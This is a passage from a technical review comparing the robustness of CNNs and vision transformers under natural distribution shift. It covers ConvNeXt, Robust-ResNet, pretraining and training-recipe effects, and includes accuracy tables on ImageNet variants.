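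Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, questioned the common view that transformers are robust because of something intrinsic to them, presumably self-attention. They found that CNNs were competitive in some relevant cases when their pretraining and fine-tuning resembled the transformers'. They called their analyses preliminary and advised researchers to study how pretraining, fine-tuning and architecture interact.

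### One recipe for 49 architectures

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 37 CNNs, 10 transformers and 2 MLP-Mixers (networks that combine patches with ordinary fully connected layers) on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs with light augmentation. Training differed only in the optimizer, which was SGD for the CNNs and AdamW for the rest, because transformers and MLP-Mixers can fail to train with SGD.

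They concluded that at comparable sizes CNNs are more robust to "natural noises" and transformers are more robust to adversarial attacks. Only one of their four natural-noise test sets measures accuracy under natural shift, so this conclusion does not clearly reverse the earlier findings. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P contain computer-made corruptions, and ImageNet-O tests whether a network can detect that an image belongs to none of its classes. On the remaining set, ImageNet-A, the transformer Swin-B came first and ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet, came second. Higher standard accuracy can't explain Swin-B's lead, because ResNeXt-101 ranked first on ordinary ImageNet images and Swin-B ranked fifth.

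The CNNs did lead on corruptions, but the shared training recipe suited the plain ViT poorly. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% on ImageNet, against 76.3% for ResNet-50. Its score on ImageNet-C (100 minus the mean corruption error) was 29.9, against 41.4 for ResNet-50. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the ViT's ImageNet-C score to 40.5 and removed nearly all of ResNet-50's lead. With DeiT's recipe, the ViT scored 41.5 on ImageNet-C and 75.1% on ImageNet.

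On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 scored 3.9% even with the unsuitable training recipe, compared with 2.1% for ResNet-50, though that test set's filtering puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. The benchmark provides little evidence that CNNs are as robust to natural shift. Tang and colleagues also found that Swin's results were closer to those of CNNs than to those of ViT or DeiT. They suspect this is because Swin, like CNNs, uses local windows and is divided into stages.

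### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, investigated which differences between CNNs and transformers matter for accuracy. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like Swin, without adding attention.

Their first change was to the training recipe. They trained for 300 epochs instead of 90, with AdamW and strong augmentation, much as DeiT and Swin do. This alone raised the ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8% on ImageNet. They then kept the recipe fixed and changed the design:

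1. They divided the blocks among the network's four stages in Swin's proportions and gave it a patchify stem with 4×4-pixel patches (79.5%).
2. They switched to depthwise convolution, in which each kernel filters a single channel (one of the layer's internal maps), and widened the network to compensate (80.5%).
3. They made the middle of each block four times as wide as its ends, as in a transformer block, and enlarged the kernels from 3×3 to 7×7 (80.6%, with less computation than before).
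4. They replaced the activation function ReLU with GELU, removed most of the activation and normalization layers, and adopted the transformers' type of normalization (81.5%).
5. They shrank the grid in separate layers between the stages, with extra normalization to keep training stable (82.0%).

ConvNeXt-T, a modernized ResNet-50, is 5.9 points more accurate on ImageNet than the original. The new training recipe contributed 2.7 of those points and the design changes contributed 3.2. Swin-T, which needs the same amount of computation as ConvNeXt-T, scores 81.3%.

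Liu and colleagues then tested the networks on shifted images without further training. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained only on ImageNet. RVT is a transformer designed to be robust.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Swin-T | 28 | 81.2 | 21.6 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
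| RVT-S | 23 | 81.9 | 25.7 | 47.7 | 34.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 82.1 | 24.2 | 47.2 | 33.8 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 83.4 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| RVT-B | 92 | 82.6 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 83.8 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 |

ConvNeXt beats the Swin of the same size on every shifted set. Pinto and colleagues found the same order in their own tests of the two base-size networks. RVT-S, the smaller RVT, beats ConvNeXt-T by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all three sets with fewer parameters, but at the larger size ConvNeXt-B beats RVT-B on all three.

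Part of ConvNeXt's lead over Swin comes from its slightly higher standard accuracy. From Swin-T to Swin-B, each extra point on ImageNet comes with about 6.5 more points on ImageNet-A, 2.4 on ImageNet-R and 1.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. At those rates, ConvNeXt-B's 0.4-point lead on ImageNet would predict leads of 2.6, 1.0 and 0.6 points on the shifted sets. Its actual leads are 0.9, 4.7 and 5.8. ConvNeXt therefore does clearly better on artworks and sketches than its standard accuracy would suggest, but a little worse on ImageNet-A. The pair of small networks shows the same pattern. These estimates are rough because the trend is based on only two Swin models.

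### Four families pretrained on ImageNet-21k

The main published case for equal robustness is a 2022 paper by Pinto and colleagues. They tested 13 released checkpoints from two CNN families (BiT and ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and Swin). All were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with its own family's recipe. The table shows the percentage accuracies of ten of the checkpoints.

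| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 25 | 74.03 | 10.97 | 39.87 | 62.70 | 27.34 |
| BiT R101x3 | 387 | 78.20 | 27.11 | 47.00 | 66.44 | 34.15 |
| BiT R152x4 | 936 | 78.16 | 30.84 | 47.57 | 67.12 | 35.08 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.53 | 52.63 | 62.46 | 75.43 | 48.64 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.29 | 58.23 | 64.57 | 76.77 | 50.08 |
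| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.58 | 61.11 | 66.01 | 77.20 | 52.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.01 | 24.17 | 43.15 | 66.25 | 18.18 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.38 | 47.08 | 61.54 | 74.28 | 45.96 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.71 | 49.72 | 59.63 | 74.74 | 45.07 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.83 | 59.52 | 64.24 | 76.65 | 48.87 |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are the fairest pair to compare. They have almost the same number of parameters, need the same amount of computation and were pretrained on the same data. Their training recipes are also similar, because Liu and colleagues modelled ConvNeXt's on those of DeiT and Swin. ConvNeXt-L is ahead by 1.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.3 on ImageNet-R and 0.1 on ImageNet-V2, while Swin-L is ahead by 1.3 points on ImageNet-A.

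Gaps this small may disappear if the models are trained again. When Liu and colleagues trained their small networks with three different random seeds, ImageNet accuracy typically had a standard deviation of around 0.1 points. Scores rise several times as fast on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, so the equivalent variation there could be half a point or more.

At the base size, ConvNeXt-B beats Swin-B on all four shifted sets, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, but it is also 0.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. Interpolating between Swin-B and Swin-L suggests that a Swin with ConvNeXt-B's ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 57% on ImageNet-A, 4 points more than ConvNeXt-B, and would be within a point of it on the other three sets. Although this Swin would have more parameters than ConvNeXt-B, the ImageNet-A result again gives some support to the view that transformers have higher effective robustness. However,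 ImageNet-A was filtered with a ResNet-50, which may put ConvNeXt, a descendant of ResNet, at some disadvantage.

The ViT rows need more caution because ViT-B/16 scores only 78.0% on ImageNet here, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured about 84% for a ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data. ConvNeXt-B's 28-point lead over this ViT on ImageNet-A therefore reflects a weak checkpoint as well as any difference in design. BiT's scores are also low, partly because the standard resizing and cropping of test images does not suit these models.

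ConvNeXt-XL has the highest accuracy on every test set in the table, but it is also much larger than Swin-L. Pinto and colleagues concluded that there is "no clear winner", based on both accuracy and calibration. Calibration measures how closely a network's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Swin-L had the lowest calibration error on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, Swin-B on ImageNet-Sketch, and ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-V2.

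The two kinds of network were also close at detecting when an image came from an unfamiliar class. Given a random pair of images, one from a familiar class and one from an unfamiliar class, ViT-L/16 was less certain about the unfamiliar one 90.6% of the time and ConvNeXt-XL 90.0% of the time.

### Pairs with equal ImageNet accuracy

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) avoids the problem of unequal standard accuracy by comparing pairs of released models that score almost the same on ImageNet. The first pair is ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, and a ViT-B/16, with 87 million, trained with DeiT III, a later and better recipe for the plain ViT design. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, where both score 85.5%. This ViT is a much stronger representative of transformers than the ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues tested.

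The second pair was trained with CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that pictures and their captions get similar vectors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors for the class names, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. Both image networks in the pair were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. The ViT-B/16 scores 67.0% on ImageNet and the ConvNeXt-B scores 66.3%.

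Vishniakov and colleagues tested all four networks on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three other sets. Within each pair, the ViT and the ConvNeXt had similar average accuracy, so their effective robustness is also similar, at least overall. However, an average can hide opposite differences on individual sets. The three other sets are also not natural shifts in the usual sense: the synthetic ImageNet-C, the ordinary ImageNet validation images with new labels, and a collection of especially hard images.

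Training method made a clearer difference than architecture. The CLIP networks scored higher than the supervised ones on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, although they were 18 to 19 points less accurate on ImageNet itself. The supervised networks scored higher on most of the other test sets.

The researchers also used ImageNet-X, labels in which people marked what is unusual about each ImageNet image, such as the pose or an object in the way. For each of 16 factors, they divided each network's error rate on the marked images by its overall error rate. The ratio was 1.43 for ConvNeXt-B and 1.45 for the ViT. In the CLIP pair, it was 1.23 for the ConvNeXt and 1.19 for the ViT. By this measure, too, the architectures are nearly equal.

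In their conclusion, Vishniakov and colleagues list robustness among the advantages of supervised ConvNeXt over supervised ViT, although they found similar averages for the two. They may have had artificial changes in mind, because ConvNeXt leads on those. When they enlarged the test images threefold and cropped the centre, ConvNeXt-B classified 68.5% correctly and the ViT 54.8%. On photorealistic computer-generated images, ConvNeXt-B scored 32.2% and the ViT 29.4%. ConvNeXt's lead on generated images shrinks as the models get larger, and the largest supervised ViT, with 632 million parameters, beats the largest ConvNeXt, with 350 million, by 1.3 points.

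The comparison uses released models, so it could not control for the number or quality of the images each network saw in training. DeiT III and ConvNeXt also use different training recipes. When such a pair gets equal results, either network is a reasonable choice for a user, but the results are weaker evidence about what each architecture contributes.

### Parts borrowed from transformers

One objection is that ConvNeXt is robust only because it imitates transformers. Liu and colleagues write that they adapted all of its design choices from vision transformers, but that CNN researchers had already studied each one separately. If a CNN needs a transformer's layout, activation function and training recipe to match a transformer's robustness, ConvNeXt's results don't show that the CNNs in use before 2022 were just as robust.

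The objection is sound for older CNNs. ConvNeXt-T has only slightly more parameters than ResNet-50 but scores 11 points higher on ImageNet-R and 10 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch.

But ConvNeXt does not use attention, which most explanations of transformers' robustness rely on. Liu and colleagues point out that depthwise convolution resembles the weighted sum in attention, because both combine information from different positions one channel at a time. However, ConvNeXt's weights stay fixed after training, while attention computes its weights from the image. ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels also span only 28 pixels of the image in the first stage, the same width as Swin's first windows, and larger kernels brought no further gain in ImageNet accuracy.

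ConvNeXt therefore shows that a network can be this robust without attention. Attention may still contribute to a transformer's robustness, since Swin might get from attention what ConvNeXt gets from some other part. Pinto and colleagues add that attention is probably not sufficient either, because the transformers they tested relied on misleading cues much as CNNs did.

A direct test would replace attention with convolution and leave the rest of the transformer unchanged. Liu and colleagues came close to this by arranging ConvNeXt blocks in the layout of a ViT. They kept the ViT's width and used one grid size throughout, then adjusted the depth to match the ViT's size. At three sizes, the convolutional versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for the ViTs. This shows that convolution can replace attention with little or no loss of accuracy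 on ordinary images, but they did not report results on shifted images for these networks.

It is also unclear how much of ConvNeXt's robustness comes from its new design, because Liu and colleagues did not report shifted accuracy for the ResNet-50 they trained with the modern recipe. A ResNet-200 that Bai and colleagues trained with DeiT's recipe provides limited evidence. It matches ConvNeXt-T's accuracy on ImageNet and scores 23.8% on ImageNet-A, against 24.2% for ConvNeXt-T. The old design with modern training is therefore about as robust on ImageNet-A as the new one at the same standard accuracy, but the ResNet-200 needs more than three times as much computation. In the same experiments, DeiT-B, which is three times as large as ConvNeXt-T, scored 27.9% on ImageNet-A with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. These figures come from two laboratories, so small differences mean little, but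 the transformer's lead of nearly 4 points over ConvNeXt-T is about the same as the gap between Swin and ConvNeXt after pretraining.

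## The case that particular design choices matter, with or without attention

ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in so many ways that its results don't show which differences make a network robust. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tried to find out by giving CNNs parts of a transformer other than attention, one at a time. Two of the four researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, had also worked on the 2021 paper that credited self-attention with the transformer's robustness. They now argued against that explanation, pointing out that the transformer blocks in that paper's hybrid network contain other parts besides attention.

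Wang and colleagues identify three changes that make a CNN more robust: a patchify stem with large patches, larger convolution kernels, and fewer activation and normalization layers.

### Baselines as accurate as DeiT-S

They started from a ResNet and replaced its ordinary 3×3 convolutions with depthwise ones. They did this in four kinds of block:

- ResNet-DW keeps the layout of the ResNet block, which is narrower in the middle than at its ends.
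- ResNet-Inverted-DW makes the middle four times as wide as the ends.
- ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW moves the depthwise convolution to the start of the inverted block, as in ConvNeXt.
- ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW moves it to the end.

They then adjusted the width and depth until each network needed about as much computation as DeiT-S, which uses 4.6 billion arithmetic operations per image. All the networks trained with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, so only the architecture differed. The table gives mean corruption error for ImageNet-C and accuracy in per cent for the other benchmarks.

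| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 9.9 | 51.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 | 41.3 | 29.1 | 10.6 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 80.0 | 41.9 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.7 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 12.9 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 79.6 | 42.5 | 29.5 | 12.1 | 49.0 |

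Wang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs match DeiT-S on ordinary images but are clearly less robust. However, the CNNs are clearly less robust only on the two synthetic sets, where they trail by 3.3 to 5.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet and their corruption error is 4.9 to 7.3 points higher. On ImageNet-R, one of the four CNNs is 0.6 points behind DeiT-S, one is level and two are ahead. On ImageNet-Sketch, all four match or beat it. So the CNNs were already practically level with DeiT-S or ahead of it on both natural sets before Wang and colleagues made any of their three changes.

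Even the plain ResNet-50 may be at least as robust on these two sets as its standard accuracy predicts. Wang and colleagues also report a ResNet-200, which scores 81.7% on ImageNet, 45.1% on ImageNet-R and 34.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. Interpolating between the two ResNets suggests that a ResNet as accurate as DeiT-S on ImageNet would score about 41.7% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as DeiT-S, and about 30.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, 1.5 points more than DeiT-S. This is a rough estimate from two networks, and their training recipes may differ.

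### The patchify stem

A standard ResNet starts with a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer, each of which halves the width, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 56 positions wide. A patchify stem with 16-pixel patches shrinks the same image to 14 positions wide in one step. To get the usual 7×7 grid at the end, Wang and colleagues removed two of the later shrinking steps, and added blocks to the third stage to keep the amount of computation about the same.

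In ResNet-DW, the 16-pixel stem lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 79.7% to 78.5% but raised it on ImageNet-R from 41.3% to 44.8% and on ImageNet-Sketch from 29.1% to 32.0%. The next table shows averages over the four block types.

| Stem | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet stem | 79.8 | 42.2 | 29.7 | 11.6 | 48.7 |
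| 4-pixel patches | 79.9 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 12.1 | 49.4 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 43.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 46.4 |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.1 | 44.5 | 31.8 | 16.9 | 43.6 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions | 79.5 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 16.5 | 48.0 |

Cutting the image into patches helps only when the patches are larger than 4 pixels. The 4-pixel stem produces the same 56×56 grid as the standard one, and it slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R in all four networks. Patches of 8 pixels give more than half of the gain on both natural sets without reducing ImageNet accuracy.

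The stem of four small convolutions helps to separate the effect of shrinking the image early from the effect of using large, non-overlapping patches. Each convolution halves the grid, so this stem shrinks the image as much as 16-pixel patches do, but with small, overlapping kernels. On Stylized-ImageNet it gains almost as much as the patches do, so early shrinking probably explains most of the improvement there. On the two natural sets it gains only a quarter to a third as much, which suggests that large, non-overlapping patches also help.

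One possible mechanism concerns noise. If a filter averages *k* × *k* pixels, each with independent noise of variance σ², each pixel has a weight of 1/*k*² and the output noise has variance

k² · (1/k²)² · σ² = σ²/k²

so doubling the patch width cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove a more general version of this for stem kernels that suppress fine detail. They also trained ResNet-50s with various stem kernels on five smaller datasets, and larger kernels gave higher accuracy on noisy images. This fits the ImageNet-C results above, where large patches reduce the error much more than the stack of small convolutions does.

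Kim and colleagues report the same pattern among released ViTs, but their evidence is weaker because they measured robustness by how far a model rose in a ranking of 1,174 models after they added noise to the images. By this measure, a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches is more robust than one with 16-pixel patches. But the two lost nearly the same amount of accuracy (16.5 and 16.9 points), and the 16-pixel version was still more accurate on the noisy images (62.2% against 58.4%). Noise suppression also does not explain why large patches help with paintings and sketches, and Wang and colleagues don't offer an explanation either.

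Against adversarial attacks, by contrast, convolutional stems do better than patchify stems. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that a convolutional stem made CNNs more resistant to attack than a stem with 4-pixel patches did. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) also found an advantage for convolutional stems, though for ConvNeXt the gain was marginal against the kind of attack used in training. A patchify stem therefore doesn't improve every kind of robustness.

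### Larger kernels

To imitate the global reach of self-attention, Wang and colleagues enlarged the depthwise kernels from 3×3 to as large as 13×13. Accuracy generally rose on both ordinary and shifted images, but the gains were smaller at the largest sizes.

Depthwise convolution makes such large kernels practical. With ordinary convolutions, enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to 5×5 would raise a ResNet-50 from 4.1 to 7.4 GFLOPs. In three of the four depthwise networks, going from 3×3 to 13×13 adds only about 0.3 GFLOPs. In ResNet-Inverted-DW it adds 1.4, because the depthwise layer is in the wide part of the block.

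Two other groups tested the effect of kernel size alone. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained ConvNeXt-T for 120 epochs with kernels from 3×3 to 51×51 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 5.2% to 10.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.9% to 31.8% on ImageNet-R. It also rose from 79.4% to 81.6% on ImageNet, so ImageNet-A accuracy rose 2.5 points for each point gained on ImageNet. When Bai and colleagues made ResNets deeper, ImageNet-A accuracy rose three to four points for each ImageNet point. Larger kernels made ConvNeXt more accurate on shifted images, but apparently by no more than its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts.

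Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in RepLKNet, a CNN with 31×31 kernels. When they replaced the kernels with 3×3 ones, accuracy fell from 29.4% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A and from 43.9% to 32.9% on ImageNet-R. They don't list the altered network's ImageNet accuracy in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the network being worse overall.

In *The Counterattack of CNNs in Self-Supervised Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared kernel sizes at equal standard accuracy. They trained modified ConvNeXt-Ts without labels for 100 epochs, then fitted a linear classifier to the features. The versions with 7×7 and 15×15 kernels both scored 74.5% on ImageNet. The 15×15 version scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.6 higher on ImageNet-A and 0.3 higher on ImageNet-R, and its ImageNet-C error was 1.6 lower. This is some evidence that large kernels add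 effective robustness, but the gains on natural images are small enough that chance could explain part of them.

Huang and colleagues trained a Swin-T the same way, and it did worse than all of their ConvNeXts on the three natural sets. It was a point more accurate on ImageNet than the ConvNeXt with 3×3 kernels, but it scored 20.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and that ConvNeXt scored 23.2%. In this setting, the CNN didn't need large kernels to beat a transformer.

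### Fewer activation and normalization layers

A ResNet block has three convolutions, each with its own normalization layer and a ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Transformer blocks have fewer normalization layers and activations. Wang and colleagues kept only one of each in every ResNet block and tested where to put them.

The position of the activation layer matters a great deal. In ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, keeping the activation after the convolution that widens the block gave 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.8% and 68.7% for the other two positions. A likely reason is that two linear layers in a row can do no more than a single linear layer, so the extra width is wasted without an activation in the wide part of the block.

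The remaining normalization layer worked best after the first convolution. With both layers in their best positions, average accuracy over the four kinds of block rose from 42.2% to 45.6% on ImageNet-R and from 29.7% to 32.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Both gains are larger than those from the 16-pixel stem. ImageNet accuracy rose by about half a point, and the networks trained up to 23% faster.

Most of the gain on ImageNet-R came from removing activations in three of the four kinds of block, and from removing normalization in the fourth, ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW. Wang and colleagues borrowed the change from ConvNeXt and don't explain why it helps. One possible explanation is that batch normalization fits shifted images less well because it rescales each channel using averages from the training images. However, Huang and colleagues improved ConvNeXt's accuracy on ordinary images in self-supervised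 training by adding batch normalization layers, so the best number of these layers may depend on how the network is trained.

### The combined network

Wang and colleagues call a network with all three changes a Robust-ResNet. It has 16-pixel patches and, except in the Inverted version, 11×11 kernels. The Inverted version has 7×7 kernels because larger ones made its training unstable. The next table again shows averages over the four kinds of block.

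| Changes | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 42.2 | 29.7 | 11.6 | 48.7 |
| Fewer layers | 80.2 | 45.6 | 32.2 | 13.1 | 46.9 |
| Stem and kernels | 78.6 | 45.4 | 31.7 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Stem and fewer layers | 79.2 | 46.9 | 33.3 | 17.6 | 41.7 |
| Kernels and fewer layers | 81.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 14.1 | 44.6 |
| All three | 79.4 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.4 | 41.7 |
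| DeiT-S, for comparison | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 42.8 |

All four Robust-ResNets beat DeiT-S on all four shifted sets. Robust-ResNet-DW scores 45.9% on ImageNet-R and 33.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 41.9% and 29.1% for DeiT-S. The best version, Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, reaches 48.7% and 35.2%. Three of the four are slightly less accurate than DeiT-S on ImageNet and the fourth is 0.1 points more accurate, so standard accuracy can't explain these leads.

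The three changes contribute differently. Without the patchify stem, the networks still trail DeiT-S on average on both synthetic sets, so the stem closes that gap. On the natural sets, the networks keep most of their gains without it, and are 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet. Only ResNet-DW depends heavily on the stem for its gains on natural images.

Large kernels add almost nothing on natural images once the other two changes are in place, moving the average by −0.3 points on ImageNet-R and +0.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Only ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW clearly benefits. The lack of benefit elsewhere may be partly a training problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the Robust-ResNets with small kernels in parallel with the large ones and then merged the two, three of the four models gained 1.3 to 3.0 points on ImageNet-R.

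They also repeated Bai and colleagues' distillation test with DeiT-S as the teacher. Distillation changed the students' accuracy on ImageNet-R by at most 0.7 points. The Robust-ResNets remained ahead of their teacher, and the unmodified baselines stayed close to it. As in the earlier experiment, a student's robustness depended much more on its own design than on its teacher.

ConvNeXt-T has milder versions of the same three features, with 4-pixel patches and 7×7 kernels. Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW beats it by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch but is 2.9 points less accurate on ImageNet. The other three Robust-ResNets score slightly lower than ConvNeXt-T on both of these shifted datasets. ConvNeXt-T would therefore be the better choice for most uses.

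Wang and colleagues also built versions as large as DeiT-B. These beat it by 1.9 to 5.8 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.2 to 5.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because they switched to ConvNeXt-B's training recipe after DeiT's brought little improvement at this size. The plain ResNet-200 also beats DeiT-B on both natural sets, by 0.4 and 2.5 points, at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. It trails only on the synthetic sets, as the smaller baselines do.

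### ImageNet-A and the risk of selection

Wang and colleagues chose the patch size, kernel size and layer positions based on scores on the same four shifted sets that they used to judge the final networks. This could inflate the results.

The first objection to the main result, luck, is not serious, although choosing the best of many variants does favour lucky runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 ResNet-18s trained with identical settings had a standard deviation of 0.26 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues tried about 15 variants of each block. If all 15 were equally good and varied by this amount, the best would score about 0.45 points above the average, far less than the gains of 3 to 4 points they report. They also trained each Robust-ResNet three times, and the averages on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch stayed within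 0.4 points of the original scores.

The other risk is that the chosen design suits these four test sets and not others. ImageNet-A is a useful check because it played no part in the published ablations, and there the Robust-ResNets do much worse than DeiT-S:

| Network | ImageNet-A, images 224 pixels wide | ImageNet-A, images 320 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| DeiT-S | 19.9 | 23.6 |
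| Robust-ResNet-DW | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| Robust-ResNet-Inverted-DW | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 14.0 | 21.2 |

The Robust-ResNets beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but they are also more accurate on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 with the same 300-epoch recipe. Interpolating between the two predicts ImageNet-A scores of about 12.6% to 16.3% for networks as accurate as the Robust-ResNets, which score 0.8 to 2.3 points lower than that. The shortfall may not be real, because the figures come from separate experiments, but there is no sign that the three changes add effective robustness on ImageNet-A.

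Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small, and larger input images narrow the gap between the Robust-ResNets and DeiT-S. Patch size can't be the whole explanation, since DeiT-S also uses 16-pixel patches. But DeiT-S keeps its 14×14 grid to the end, while the Robust-ResNets shrink theirs to 7×7 and might lose small objects as a result. The Robust-ResNets may also be at a disadvantage because they descend from ResNet, and ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

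No other group seems to have retrained the complete Robust-ResNet and tested it under natural shift. The ConvNeXt experiments support the benefit of larger kernels, at least for accuracy under shift, but they don't test the 16-pixel stem or the removal of layers. However, on *CNS-Bench* (2025), a set of generated images that nobody could have used to choose these designs, ConvNeXt was less robust than a ViT trained with the DeiT III recipe, despite higher accuracy on ordinary images.

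Wang and colleagues made their changes only in CNNs, so their results, like ConvNeXt's, don't show whether attention would improve the robustness of a network that already has the other parts.

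## What must be equal in a fair comparison

Ideally, a test of whether attention makes a network robust would compare two networks that differ only in whether they use attention or convolution. In practice, the networks also differ in size, training recipe, pretraining data or the preparation of the test images, often in several of these at once. These differences can matter more than the choice between attention and convolution. On ImageNet-A, for example, removing ConvNeXt-B's pretraining lowers its accuracy by six times the gap between it and Swin-B.

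### The training recipe

The ViT-B/16 checkpoint that Pinto and colleagues tested scores 78.0% on ImageNet. In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) trained practically the same network with a better recipe and reached 85.7% (Vishniakov and colleagues measured 85.5%). Both versions were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The gap is larger on ImageNet-V2, where the first scores 66.3% and the second 76.5%.

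The recipe probably doesn't explain all of this, because the first checkpoint is unusually weak. Touvron and colleagues list an older ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data and image size at 84.0%, and the DeiT III recipe improves on it by 1.7 points. For the larger ViT-L/16, the recipe adds 3.0 points. Even the smaller gain is about twice the 0.8-point gap between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on ImageNet in the main tests of Pinto and colleagues.

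Touvron and colleagues report results for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone as they changed the recipe step by step. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, RandAugment, 300 epochs | 80.9 | 68.5 |
| Binary cross-entropy loss | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| LayerScale added | 82.5 | 71.4 |
| 400 epochs | 82.7 | 72.2 |
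| 3-Augment in place of RandAugment | 83.1 | 72.6 |

Most of the gain on ImageNet-V2 comes from the loss function. Ordinary cross-entropy is computed on class probabilities that add up to 1, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which suits training images that Mixup or CutMix has combined from two pictures. 3-Augment turns each training image grey, blurs it or inverts its bright tones. LayerScale, which uses learned factors to scale each layer's contribution, is arguably part of the architecture, but it made no difference on ImageNet-V2. A transformer can therefore gain 4 points under natural shift with its attention layers unchanged.

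CNNs benefit from better training recipes too. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained an unmodified ResNet-50 for 600 epochs with binary cross-entropy, strong augmentation and an optimizer suited to large batches. It reached 80.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard PyTorch version. With this training, the 2015 design comes within one percentage point of Swin-T on both ImageNet (80.4% against 81.3%) and ImageNet-V2 (68.7% against 69.5%).

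The 300-epoch version of the recipe brought a ResNet-50 to 79.8% accuracy. Liu and colleagues started their redesign from a ResNet-50 that scored 78.8% after 300 epochs, so better tuning alone might have produced some of the 3.2 points they gained by changing the design to ConvNeXt.

*CNS-Bench* can be used to compare recipes under 14 kinds of shift, such as heavy snow, fog and painting style. The researchers used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under these shifts. For each class and shift, they trained a small add-on to the generator and increased its strength in five steps to make the same picture snowier or more painterly. The images are realistic but synthetic by the definition used here.

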